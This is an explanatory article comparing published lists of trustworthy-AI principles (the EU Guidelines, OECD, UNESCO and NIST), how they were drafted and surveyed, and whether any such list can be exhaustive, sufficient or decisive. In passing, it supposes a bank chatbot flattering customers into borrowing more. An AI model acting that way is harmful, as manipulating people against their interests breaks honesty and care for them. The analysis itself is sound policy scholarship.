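# Can lists of principles for trustworthy AI be exhaustive, and how do they guide practitioners?

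## What are lists of principles for trustworthy AI?

A list of principles for trustworthy AI is a published set of conditions that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the people who make and run it, should meet to deserve trust. Governments, companies and expert groups have issued hundreds of such lists. They typically name aims such as safety, privacy, fairness and human control, and leave the organisations that build or use AI to work out what those aims require in a particular case.

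One of the most widely reused lists comes from the European Union. In 2018 the European Commission appointed the 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the EU expert group), which presented the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the EU Guidelines) in April 2019. The EU Guidelines center on seven requirements, which the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) officially summarizes. A bank that uses an AI system to help decide who gets a loan can illustrate all seven.

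1. Human agency and oversight. People who deal with an AI system should be able to make informed decisions of their own, and someone should be in a position to supervise it. At the bank, a loan officer can overrule the system's recommendation.
2. Technical robustness and safety. The system should be accurate, reliable and secure against attack, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong. If the model starts to return odd scores, the bank goes back to assessing applications by hand.
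3. Privacy and data governance. The organisation should protect personal data, look after their quality and control who has access to them. The bank keeps customers' pharmacy payments out of the model, and only named staff can open the training records.
4. Transparency. People should know that they are dealing with an AI system, what it can and cannot do, and why it reached its decision, in terms that suit them. A refused applicant gets the reasons in plain language, while an auditor can trace the refusal to a particular version of the model and the data behind it.
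5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Developers should avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible to people with disabilities and involve those it affects. The bank checks whether the model turns down women more often than men with the same finances, and makes sure that the application form works with a screen reader.
6. Societal and environmental well-being. AI should benefit all human beings, including future generations, and its makers should consider its effects on society and on the environment. The bank looks at the electricity its model consumes, and at whether automated refusals are cutting a whole district off from credit.
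7. Accountability. Someone should answer for the system and its results, auditors should be able to examine it, and people it has wronged should have a way to obtain redress. A wrongly refused applicant can complain to an office with the power to reverse the decision.

### The layers of the EU Guidelines

These requirements form the middle layer of a three-layer document. The layer above consists of four ethical principles, which the EU expert group based on the fundamental rights in EU law. Respect for human autonomy means that people keep control over their own lives and choices, so that an AI system does not coerce, deceive or manipulate them. Prevention of harm covers physical and mental harm, especially to vulnerable people, and harm to the natural environment. Fairness has a substantive side (a just distribution of benefits and burdens, without unfair bias) and a procedural side (the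 chance to contest a decision and obtain redress). Explicability means that an organisation is open about what its system is for and what it can do, and that people affected by a decision can, as far as possible, get an explanation of it.

The expert group linked each requirement to one or more of these principles. Human agency and oversight follows from autonomy, and transparency from explicability. Technical robustness and privacy both follow from prevention of harm. Non-discrimination follows from fairness, and so does accountability, since redress is part of procedural fairness. Societal and environmental well-being follows from both fairness and prevention of harm.

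The bottom layer is an assessment list, a set of questions a team uses to check its own system against the requirements. The expert group presented the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020. In the example of the refused loan, explicability is the general aim, transparency is the requirement that follows from it, and the matching question is whether the bank's team has explained the system's decisions to its users.

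A principle is a general ethical aim, such as fairness, that does not by itself settle what to build. A requirement is a condition that an AI system or its makers should meet, and it follows from one or more principles. Practitioners, who have to meet these requirements, are the people who design, build, test, buy or deploy AI systems. Outside the EU Guidelines, writers use these words loosely and often call a whole list "AI principles", even when it also contains requirements.

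The expert group also divided trustworthy AI into three components. In the European Commission's summary, trustworthy AI is lawful (it respects all applicable laws and regulations), ethical (it respects ethical principles and values), and robust (both technically and with regard to its social environment). The group held that each component is necessary and that none is enough alone. A loan model can comply with every statute and still treat applicants in a way that most people would call unfair, because legislators have not yet dealt with the practice. A model built with the best intentions can still do damage if it is unreliable. The EU Guidelines offer guidance on the ethical and robust components and largely leave lawfulness to the law. The word "robust" also appears in the second requirement, which concerns the technical side and is narrower than the component.

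### Three other lists

Six weeks after the EU Guidelines appeared, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments. It is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment and are expected to do their best to carry it out. By its most recent revision, in May 2024, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed it, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. That revision added provisions on misinformation that AI amplifies and on mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely retire a system that shows undesired behaviour, as well as an explicit reference to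 environmental sustainability.

The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) followed in November 2021 with its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. It begins with four broad values: human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles follow, and then areas of policy action, beginning with ethical impact assessment and ethical governance. The Recommendation is mainly for member states.

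In the United States, the closest equivalent comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and standards. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations managing the risks of AI. The third chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), has seven entries, which the agency calls characteristics of trustworthy AI systems. Version 1.0 of the framework is still current, but on December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence".

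The table takes the seven EU requirements as its rows and shows the nearest entry in each of the other lists.

| EU Guidelines | OECD (2024 version) | UNESCO | NIST (version 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Part of the entry on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Human oversight and determination | No entry; human intervention comes under "safe" |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Safety and security | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
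| Privacy and data governance | Part of the entry on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Right to privacy, and data protection | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Part of the entry on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Fairness and non-discrimination | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
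| Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Sustainability | No entry |
| Accountability | Accountability | Responsibility and accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| No matching requirement | None | Proportionality and do no harm; awareness and literacy; multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration | None |

Safety, privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability appear in all four lists, though not always as separate headings. The same heading can also cover different things. The refused applicant's ability to contest the bank's decision falls mainly under accountability in the EU Guidelines, which includes redress. The OECD list covers it under transparency, which calls for information that enables people to challenge an output that has harmed them. Traceability, which means keeping records that show how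 a system reached a result, belongs to transparency in the EU Guidelines. The OECD list placed it under robustness, security and safety until the 2024 revision moved it to accountability. A bank that kept good records would satisfy both lists, but a reader who compared only the headings would miss this overlap.

The lists also differ in how finely they divide their subject. NIST splits what the EU expert group treats as technical robustness into three characteristics, and separates transparency from explainability and interpretability. For NIST, transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why it made that decision and what the result means to the user. The EU's single transparency requirement covers most of this. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how much a list contains. The OECD's five principles,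 for example, cover labour rights and intellectual property, neither of which is a heading in any of the four lists.

The lists also differ in how their entries relate to one another. The EU expert group gave its seven requirements equal importance, but acknowledged that context matters and that the requirements can conflict. The OECD describes its principles as complementary and asks readers to consider them as a whole. NIST gives its list more structure, treating validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency as a characteristic that relates to all the others. It adds that the full set rarely applies in every setting, and that some characteristics will matter more than others in a given case.

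Some of the mismatches are in content, not just arrangement. NIST has no characteristic for the well-being of society or the environment. Its definition of safety, taken from an international technical standard, does rule out states that endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". That would cover a chemical plant whose control software causes a spill, but hardly the electricity that the bank's model uses. Governments have taken opposite approaches to misinformation. The OECD's members added it to their principles in 2024. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework, according to a notice on the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

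UNESCO's list has three entries with no direct match among the EU requirements. The first, proportionality, concerns whether to use AI at all. The method should suit a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim needs, so the bank would have to justify automating its loan decisions before asking how to do so fairly. The second, awareness and literacy, concerns the public's understanding of AI, and the third concerns who takes part in governing it. The UNESCO text also contains outright bans, and Digital Watch's news report *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* mentions those on mass surveillance and on social scoring, the practice of rating people on their general behaviour.

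Even here, a subject without a heading may still be covered. NIST makes everyone involved with a system jointly responsible for deciding whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for the purpose, which is close to UNESCO's proportionality. This appears in the introduction to NIST's chapter on trustworthiness, not among the seven characteristics, so a practitioner who worked only from the headings would miss it.

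It is hard to tell whether a list of principles for trustworthy AI is complete, or could be. UNESCO's list has public understanding of AI as a separate entry and the EU's does not, so either the EU list has a gap or the subject belongs under one of its wider headings, perhaps human agency. The EU expert group called its own list non-exhaustive, but a longer or better one might still be exhaustive.

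Another question is how such a list helps the person building a system. The data scientist at the bank who reads that the loan model must be fair still has to decide which groups of applicants to compare, on what measure, and how large a difference to tolerate. This question is connected to whether a list can be exhaustive, because the easiest way to leave nothing out is to write very broad entries, which give her little help with those decisions.

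## How are the lists made, and does their agreement show that nothing is missing?

Groups write lists of principles for trustworthy AI in three main ways, and each tends to leave a different gap. A list derived from legally protected rights can miss what the law does not protect. A list merged from earlier lists misses whatever none of them mention. A list negotiated until every participant accepts the same text misses whatever any participant refused to accept.

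The EU expert group used all three methods in the nine months it had for the work. It published the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) for comment in December 2018 and the final EU Guidelines the following April. Because both versions are public, readers can see where the entries came from and what happened to them.

### Deriving principles from legal rights

The expert group started from the EU Treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. From these and from international human rights law, it picked out five families of rights that it thought especially relevant to AI: human dignity; the freedom of the individual; democracy, justice and the rule of law; equality, non-discrimination and solidarity; and citizens' rights, such as access to public documents. It planned to move from these rights to ethical principles, and then to more concrete "values"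 that would guide people who build AI.

The draft's one worked example starts with human dignity, the idea that people have worth simply because they are human. If so, they should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. People need enough information to choose freely, so autonomy requires informed consent. A bank that uses an AI model to score loan applicants would then have to tell them about the model before they agree to let it assess them.

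Each step is plausible, but none follows logically from the one before. Dignity could just as well lead to privacy, or to a rule against scoring people at all. The expert group cautioned that the relationship between rights, principles and values only appears linear, and that values may often come before the other two. Some of the draft's content is not based on any human right. Its passage on avoiding harm, for example, extends to animals, although the group described its approach as one in which the human being has "a unique status of primacy".

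The group also credited a separate project, AI4People, with proposing and justifying the draft's five principles, so the Charter lent authority to principles that already existed. That authority was useful in a group of 52 people, because people who disagree about ethics may still accept the same treaties. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the expert group at the European Commission, describes the decision to build on fundamental rights as an important step towards common ground. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 had set a precedent by applying human rights to biology and medicine.

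### Merging earlier lists

AI4People was a European initiative that began in February 2018, with a scientific committee under the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Rather than write another list from scratch, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, compared six existing documents: the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles from the engineers' association IEEE, a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), a report by a committee of the UK House of Lords, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups. They counted 47 principles in the six documents. The EU expert group, describing the same exercise a month later, put the number at 45.

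The AI4People committee borrowed a scheme from medicine to organize these. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out its four principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook first published in 1979. Beneficence means doing good, and non-maleficence means doing no harm. Autonomy is the patient's right to decide about treatment, and justice concerns the fair distribution of resources such as new therapies. Philosophers have long argued over whether the four principles are adequate even for medicine, but the principles are easy to remember and doctors already knew them.

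Most of the 47 principles fitted under these headings. Beneficence covered well-being, the common good and sustainability. Non-maleficence covered privacy and warnings about an AI arms race. Autonomy needed some adapting, because people who use AI willingly hand over some decisions, whereas patients usually lose autonomy through illness. The committee therefore proposed that people keep the power to choose which decisions they delegate and to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. Justice covered removing discrimination, sharing benefits, and defending institutions such as social insurance.

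All six documents also referred in some way to the need to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone accountable for them, but biomedical ethics had no separate heading for this. Floridi and colleagues therefore added a fifth principle, explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. They concluded that the five principles captured the meaning of all 47.

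That conclusion concerns only six documents. Merging lists can expose a gap, as it did when the committee compared an old scheme with new material, found something that did not fit, and added explicability. But merging cannot reveal anything that all the sources lack, and it can hide differences between them. The Montreal Declaration calls for AI to promote the well-being of "all sentient creatures", which includes animals, while the IEEE principles refer to human well-being. Both appear under beneficence, so a reader who sees only that heading cannot tell whether it covers animals.

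The EU expert group adopted the five principles almost unchanged in its draft. This was not a fully independent endorsement, because two AI4People authors, Floridi and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, were also members of the group.

### From ten requirements to seven

The December draft listed ten requirements below the five principles, in alphabetical order to stress that the requirements were equally important. Over the next six weeks, the European Commission received more than 500 comments on the draft. The final text has seven requirements, and the table shows what happened to the original ten.

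| Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for (and enhancement of) human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Respect for privacy; data governance | Privacy and data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Design for all; non-discrimination | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
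| No matching requirement | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Accountability | Accountability |

Four pairs of entries were merged and two entries kept their names, which reduced the list from ten entries to six. Adding societal and environmental well-being brought the total to seven. The list is therefore three entries shorter, although its headings cover one more subject.

Even that subject was not entirely new, since the draft had covered the environment under both non-maleficence and safety, and threats to the democratic process under non-maleficence. In April the expert group gathered this scattered material under its own heading. This matters to practitioners because the assessment list follows the requirements. The bank's team would now see a question about its model's effect on the environment, where before it might have had to find the point in a paragraph about something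 else.

The first principle in the December draft was beneficence, which held that AI systems should improve individual and collective well-being. The April version dropped it, leaving four principles. Smuha counts beneficence among the most controversial points in the group's discussions. Part of it survives at the level below the principles, in the new requirement on well-being, under which AI should still benefit all human beings. A loan model that harmed nobody and helped nobody would have fallen short of the draft's first principle, but it could satisfy all four final principles and fail only the well-being requirement.

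The three components of trustworthy AI have a similar history. The draft had two, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness, and ethical purpose included compliance with the law. Many commenters objected that this mixed up law and ethics, so the group set up a small legal task force and separated "lawful" from "ethical".

Between December and April, the number of components rose from two to three, while the principles fell from five to four and the requirements from ten to seven. As with NIST's finer divisions, these counts reflect how the group arranged its material more than its coverage (the extent to which every morally relevant consideration falls under some entry). In Smuha's outline, the seven final requirements have 23 sub-headings, including accuracy, traceability and redress. The same document could therefore be correctly described as a list of four, seven or 23 entries.

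### The dispute over red lines

The negotiations had their clearest effect on what the expert group was prepared to forbid. According to the journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, the group initially asked two of its members to draw up red lines, which are uses of AI that are ruled out whatever their benefits. They were Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

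According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed to remove the term from the entire document. The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". He concluded that it no longer had any non-negotiable ethical principles, and objected that not everything is negotiable, least of all fundamental rights.

All four subjects appear, but as "critical concerns". The December draft already had that heading, with a note that members had not agreed on how far these areas raised concerns. The draft's wording also varied in strength. In its discussion of citizens' rights, the expert group wrote that citizens should "never" be subject to systematic scoring by government. A few pages later it wrote only that large-scale scoring by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy, especially when it is disproportionate. A prohibition was lost, but someone who checked the document's coverage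 by comparing headings would not notice, since each of the four subjects has its own paragraph.

Critics attributed this to the group's membership. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobby associations, industry had 26 of the 52 members. Four members were ethics specialists, and ten came from groups that defend consumers or civil rights. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, herself a member, said that the group was too dominated by industry and included no academic expert on data protection. She also said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby association DigitalEurope, had got the term "red lines" removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

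AlgorithmWatch, the advocacy organisation that published the article in English, was not neutral. It had already criticised the draft in a comment titled *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*. Smuha, the group's coordinator, was not neutral either, but her article contains the fullest reply to the charge. The group adopted the text by consensus and not by vote, so no set of members could impose its views on the rest. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, and none did. On the most controversial points, including beneficence and the risks of very advanced AI, members often did not divide by stakeholder group.

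Smuha also quotes two passages that count against Metzinger's reading of the final text. In one, the group states that certain fundamental rights and the principles linked to them, such as human dignity, are absolute and that nobody may balance them against other aims. In the other, it states that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, development and use of the system "should not proceed in that form". In a second report, published in June 2019 with policy recommendations, the group called for exploring binding rules on the critical concerns.

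These replies answer part of the complaint. A consensus rule stops any one camp from writing its own wishes into the text, but it also lets any camp keep something out, and Metzinger and Pachl were complaining about a deletion. The signatures are weak evidence of agreement on particular points, because the first page of the EU Guidelines says that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in the document. An absolute right such as human dignity still leaves each organisation to decide whether its system violates that right, whereas a red line on scoring citizens would have settled that case in advance.

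The quarrel over long-term risks fits Smuha's description better than the critics'. The draft had a section on artificial consciousness, machines that make and act on their own moral judgements, and AI that improves itself without supervision. In 2018 the expert group thought these seemed to belong to the very distant future and might be improbable, but noted that the harm could be very high. It called the section highly controversial and asked the public for views. The public was as divided as the members, who argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting. Klöver and Fanta report that the strongest resistance came from two academics, Dignum and Floridi, who threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed. The final text keeps a short passage on longer-term concerns, so Klöver and Fanta overstate the change when they write that the section disappeared completely. In a footnote,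 the group names the examples and adds that many people consider them unrealistic.

Metzinger signed despite all this. In an article he wrote that April, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the result a compromise he is not proud of, but also the best text in the world on its subject.

### What surveys of the lists found

While the expert group was at work, dozens of other organisations were publishing lists of their own, and researchers began to collect and compare them. The largest of four well-known surveys is by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, who examined 200 documents from 37 countries and also summarised the three earlier surveys. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena had compared 84 documents in 2019, and Jessica Fjeld and colleagues compared 36 in 2020. Thilo Hagendorff, also in 2020, compared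 22. (Corrêa and colleagues give Hagendorff's sample as 21, but the percentages they quote from it work out only with 22.)

The table gives the share of documents that named each of four principles in the three earlier surveys, as Corrêa and colleagues report them.

| Principle | Jobin (84 documents) | Hagendorff (22) | Fjeld (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 86% | 68% | 94% |
| Justice or fairness | 81% | 77% | 100% |
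| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 77% | 97% |
| Privacy | 56% | 77% | 97% |

The main finding is that the same four principles rank high in every survey. Jobin and colleagues found a fifth, non-maleficence, in 71% of their documents. Fjeld and colleagues found safety and security in 81% of theirs, and human control of technology in 69%. But the figures for a single principle vary a good deal between surveys. Privacy appears in little more than half of the documents in one survey and in nearly all of them in another. Corrêa and colleagues collected 137 descriptions of privacy from their 200 documents, or roughly 69% if each description came from a different document.

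Much of this variation comes from the surveyors' choices. Fjeld and colleagues concentrated on prominent documents and used eight broad themes, so a document could count towards a theme by including any of several related principles. Hagendorff left out most company policies and most documents with a purely national scope, but kept those that had proved relevant to the international debate. Jobin and colleagues used 11 headings and a wider range of documents.

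To sort the principles in 200 documents, Corrêa and colleagues began with 17 principles taken from earlier work, and a team of ten divided up the documents and looked for them. After this first reading, they folded accessibility and inclusion into diversity, and auditability into transparency. Solidarity was on the starting list but is not on the final one. They also added four principles: the rights of children and adolescents, education, labour rights, and truthfulness. One team member then reread all the documents to apply the categories consistently. The final list also has 17 principles.

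### The argument from agreement

These surveys can seem like evidence that the lists are complete. Governments, companies and campaigners in many countries have thought about what AI must do to deserve trust, and they keep arriving at the same few principles. The argument is that if something important were missing, one of these groups would probably have noticed it and others would have taken it up.

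This reasoning has some merit, because the overlap between separate searches can be used to estimate how much both have missed. Suppose two proofreaders check the same book separately and each finds 20 errors, 18 of them the same. The first reader caught 18 of the second reader's 20, or 90%, and so probably catches about 90% of all the errors in the book. That puts the total at about 22 (20 divided by 0.9). The two have found 22 between them, so hardly any can be left. If only five errors had been the same, the first reader's rate would be 25% and the estimated total 80. The two would have found 35, leaving about 45.

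The calculation fails if the readers looked at each other's pages, if both tend to overlook the same kind of error, such as mistakes in the footnotes, or if they count two different errors as one. All three problems occur with lists of AI principles.

The lists borrow from one another. AI4People merged the Montreal Declaration and the Asilomar Principles with four other documents, and the EU expert group then adopted the result. Jobin and colleagues counted the Montreal Declaration, AI4People and the EU Guidelines separately in their sample, so a principle that began in Montreal could count three times, although the second and third groups had read the first. Vayena, one of the three researchers who conducted that survey, also co-wrote AI4People. In the sample of Corrêa and colleagues, five documents come from IBM, four from Microsoft and three from UNESCO. None of this is improper, and a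 group that ignored earlier work would probably write a worse list. But because the documents draw on one another, agreement among 84 of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among 84 independent opinions.

The writers may also share blind spots, since many of them come from the same places. Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected, 58 come from the United States, 24 from the United Kingdom and 20 from Germany. Seven come from Latin America. South America, Africa and Oceania together make up less than 4.5% of the sample. This imbalance partly reflects who publishes such lists and partly how the researchers searched. They started from two public collections, one of which had no documents from Latin America, and they could read only English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. They say that the sample is incomplete.

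Two lists that use the same word may not agree. Fjeld and colleagues found documents that described one principle in different and even opposite ways, and Corrêa and colleagues relay an example about privacy. A 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards mentioned that AI can be used to obtain more information about people than they have consented to give. An Indian government discussion paper argued that the public must become much more aware of data collection for its consent to be meaningful. A survey that counts headings records both documents as supporting privacy, but for the bank, the first view might permit inferring an applicant's health from pharmacy payments, while the second would require asking the applicant first.

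Surveys of this kind are also poorly suited to finding rare concerns. In their second reading, Corrêa and colleagues added a new principle only if more than ten documents mentioned it and it did not fit an existing category. That rule is sensible for describing what the lists have in common, but it excludes a concern raised in only ten of the 200 documents, however serious it is. Sustainability is above that threshold but shows the same difficulty. It appeared in only 16% of the documents that Jobin and colleagues examined and in 4% of Hagendorff's, yet few people would conclude that it hardly matters. The EU expert group had no requirement for it in December 2018 but had added one by April.

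There is direct evidence that earlier searches missed some principles. Corrêa and colleagues began with a list of 17 drawn from previous surveys and then added four more, including labour rights and the rights of children, neither of which is obscure. One reason they give for such additions is that they were at first unaware of these principles in the debate.

A defender of the argument can accept all of this and point to traditions that developed separately. Beauchamp and Childress wrote for doctors and medical researchers, and human rights law grew out of the Universal Declaration of 1948. Both arrived at respect for a person's own choices, protection from harm and fair treatment decades before anyone wrote a list for AI, so neither could have copied one. Floridi and colleagues called the overlap between the six documents they compared "impressive and reassuring", and thought the medical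 principles adapted surprisingly well to AI. This is the best reply available, and it gives good reason to expect autonomy, protection from harm and fairness on any serious list.

The agreement is less convincing as evidence that a list has no gaps. The two traditions are less separate than they look, since the Oviedo Convention had already joined them in 1997. They also fit together partly because the headings are so broad that almost any concern can go under "do good" or "do no harm". And after almost forty years of use, the medical principles still needed a fifth when people applied them to AI.

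A harder test would be to ask people from traditions that the surveys barely represent to write a list before reading the existing ones, and then check which of their principles do not fit the existing lists. The surveys cannot replace this test. Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues examined, for example, only one came from a religious institution, the Vatican's Rome Call for AI Ethics.

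## What would it mean for such a list to be exhaustive?

A list of principles can be exhaustive in four senses.

- Coverage. A list has full coverage if every morally relevant consideration falls under some entry. A morally relevant consideration is any fact that counts for or against building or using a system, such as the harm it does to a refused applicant.
- Sufficiency. A list is sufficient if a system that meets every entry is thereby trustworthy.
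- Decisiveness. A list is decisive if it settles what to do in every case, including cases where entries conflict. One practical test is whether two people who know the same facts, but hold different moral views, would reach the same answer by applying it.
- Durability. A list is durable if it keeps its coverage as technology and society change.

Agreement between published lists is, at best, evidence of coverage. It provides little evidence of the other three properties, because a list can have one without having another.

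Suppose the bank's list names every consideration anyone could raise about its loan model, but only requires the team to examine each one. This list has full coverage, but it is not sufficient, because a team could examine the harm to poor applicants, find it serious, and release the model anyway while still meeting every entry.

It is rarer for a list to be sufficient without having coverage. A charity might allow its staff only one AI system, the offline spelling checker in their word processor. If that program is trustworthy, then every system that satisfies the charity's rule is trustworthy, even though the rule does not mention fairness, privacy or anything else of moral importance. Most lists are less restrictive, and a gap in their coverage usually makes them insufficient too, because a system can meet every entry and still fail on something serious that the list leaves out.

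A manager could choose between two models by buying the more accurate one, or the cheaper one if they are equally accurate, and tossing a coin if the prices are equal too. This rule is decisive, but its coverage is very poor because it considers only accuracy and price. Coverage may also not be durable. A list that covered everything relevant to a bank's loan models in 2018 could become incomplete once the bank gave its customers a chatbot, because a chatbot, unlike a scoring model, can flatter someone into borrowing more.

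### What the EU expert group claimed for its list

The EU expert group wrote that its list of seven requirements "is non-exhaustive", one of four statements it made about the limits of its own work. It therefore does not claim coverage, since something may matter for trustworthy AI and fall under none of the seven headings. The statement also undermines any claim to sufficiency, because a system could meet all seven requirements and still fail on something the list omits.

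The group went further about assessment lists, writing that such a list "will never be exhaustive". "Never" includes future versions, so the group was claiming neither coverage nor durability. It added that trustworthy AI is not a matter of ticking boxes, and that teams must keep identifying requirements throughout a system's life. A team with a good answer to every question therefore still has work to do, so the group was not claiming sufficiency either. The group soon had to revise its own questions. More than 350 stakeholders took part in a pilot of an early version, according to the European Commission, and the revised list appeared 15 months after the EU Guidelines.

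The group states that each of the three components (lawful, ethical and robust) is necessary but not sufficient, which leaves open whether the three together are enough. It adds in a footnote that additional conditions may be necessary, or may become so. The three together may therefore not be sufficient now, and even if they are, they may not remain so.

These statements don't address decisiveness, and the group gave up any claim to it elsewhere by acknowledging that its requirements can conflict. AlgorithmWatch, in its comment on the 2018 draft, had already asked for a procedure for weighting the principles when people disagree about which should come first. Failing that, it wanted the group to admit that the framework relied on people trading principles off by intuition.

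Short summaries tend to lose these qualifications. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, one of whose founders sat in the expert group, said in its announcement of the EU Guidelines that they contain seven requirements AI systems should meet "in order to be deemed trustworthy". Strictly, this means the requirements are necessary, but a hurried reader or a company selling an AI system can easily take it to mean that meeting all seven is sufficient, which the group did not claim.

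Similar disclaimers appear in later EU documents. A 2024 draft of the code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots) classified large-scale risks. The drafters described the classification as "non-exhaustive" and expected it to change with science and society, so they claimed neither full coverage nor durability. ALLAI's *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) quotes this disclaimer but still objects that the list of risks is insufficient. The objection is fair, because admitting that something may be missing does not justify leaving out a risk that the drafters could have named.

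### Why coverage is cheap

A list with the single entry "do what is right" has full coverage, because every morally relevant consideration bears on what is right. The list is also sufficient, because a system that did right in every respect would deserve trust, and it is durable, because no invention could make it out of date. It fails only on decisiveness. It gives the bank's data scientist no guidance, because she can apply it only if she already knows what is right.

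Most published lists are more specific than this. Three lists that the bank could adopt for its loan model illustrate the effect of adding detail.

- List A: Do what is right.
- List B: Treat applicants fairly. Protect their personal data. Explain decisions to them.
- List C: Among applicants with the same income and debts, keep the approval rates of women and men within two percentage points of each other. Delete payment records after 24 months. Send every refused applicant the three factors that counted most against them.

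The table applies each list to four discoveries that the bank's team might make.

| Discovery | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approval rate for women is five points below that for men with the same income and debts | Covers it, leaves it open | Covers it, leaves it open | Settles it: the model fails |
| The model approves people over 60 less often than younger people with the same finances | Covers it, leaves it open | Covers it, leaves it open | No entry applies |
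| The model infers illness from last month's pharmacy payments | Covers it, leaves it open | Covers it, leaves it open | No entry applies |
| The model uses far more electricity than a simpler one that works as well | Covers it, leaves it open | No entry applies | No entry applies |

List B leaves the same cases open as List A, but it is more useful because it shows the team where to look. Someone who has to treat applicants fairly will at least think of comparing groups. List C specifies exactly what the data scientist should do about women and men, but it gives her no reason to look at applicants' ages.

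This pattern arises because whatever falls under a narrow entry also falls under the broad entry it replaces, but the reverse is not true. Making an entry more detailed therefore cannot increase coverage and may reduce it. The only way to restore the lost coverage is to add more entries, and their number grows quickly. To recover what "treat applicants fairly" covered, the bank might compare applicants by sex, age, ethnic origin and disability. If it does so for three outcomes (approval, interest rate and size of loan) and five kinds of loan, it needs 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 rules. Those rules would miss a model that is fair to women and to older people but unfair to older women. Four characteristics form six pairs, so checking every pair adds 6 × 3 × 5 = 90 rules, bringing the total to 150. The bank would still have no rule for a group it had not thought of, such as people who have recently moved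 house.

A sensible compromise, better than either kind of list alone, is to keep the broad entries and put detailed ones underneath, as the EU expert group did with its principles, requirements and assessment questions. The detailed entries give a team precise instructions for the problems that the list's writers foresaw. The broad entries cover the rest, but only as a general reminder. A list like this may therefore be both comprehensive and practical as a whole, yet give a team little practical help with an unforeseen problem. Some philosophers argue that no finite set of rules could do better.

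### Can a system meet every entry and still be wrong?

Sufficiency matters most to someone who has to approve a system, because the reason for completing a checklist is to know whether to go ahead. The best-known attack on the idea that a checklist can be sufficient is a satire written as a research paper. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) describes an invented company that turns elderly people into a nutritious slurry, which it sells as a remedy for food shortages and an ageing population. The company has run out of volunteers, so it builds an algorithm that uses social media and communications data to find people with few social connections. A computer vision system picks out those who look older than 60, and drones collect them.

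The authors pose as consultants who audit the system for fairness, accountability and transparency, three principles that many researchers and companies had adopted. For fairness, they test it on 900 images and find that it selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender, but far smaller shares of most other groups, down to 0.7%. The company's engineers add data on 3,000 more people, mainly women, transgender people and people of colour. The system then selects between 41.2% and 56.9% of each group. The share for white men who are not transgender is still 44.6%, so the system has become fairer by selecting more people from the other groups.

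For accountability, each person selected has ten seconds to tell the drone they object, and anyone who objects can speak to a human operator who can reverse the decision. Relatives have 30 days to appeal afterwards. If they win, the company offers them another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists every variable behind the decision, including the number of birthday cards received, and a public website lets people try the model on their own photographs. The company also promises not to sue researchers who examine its software.

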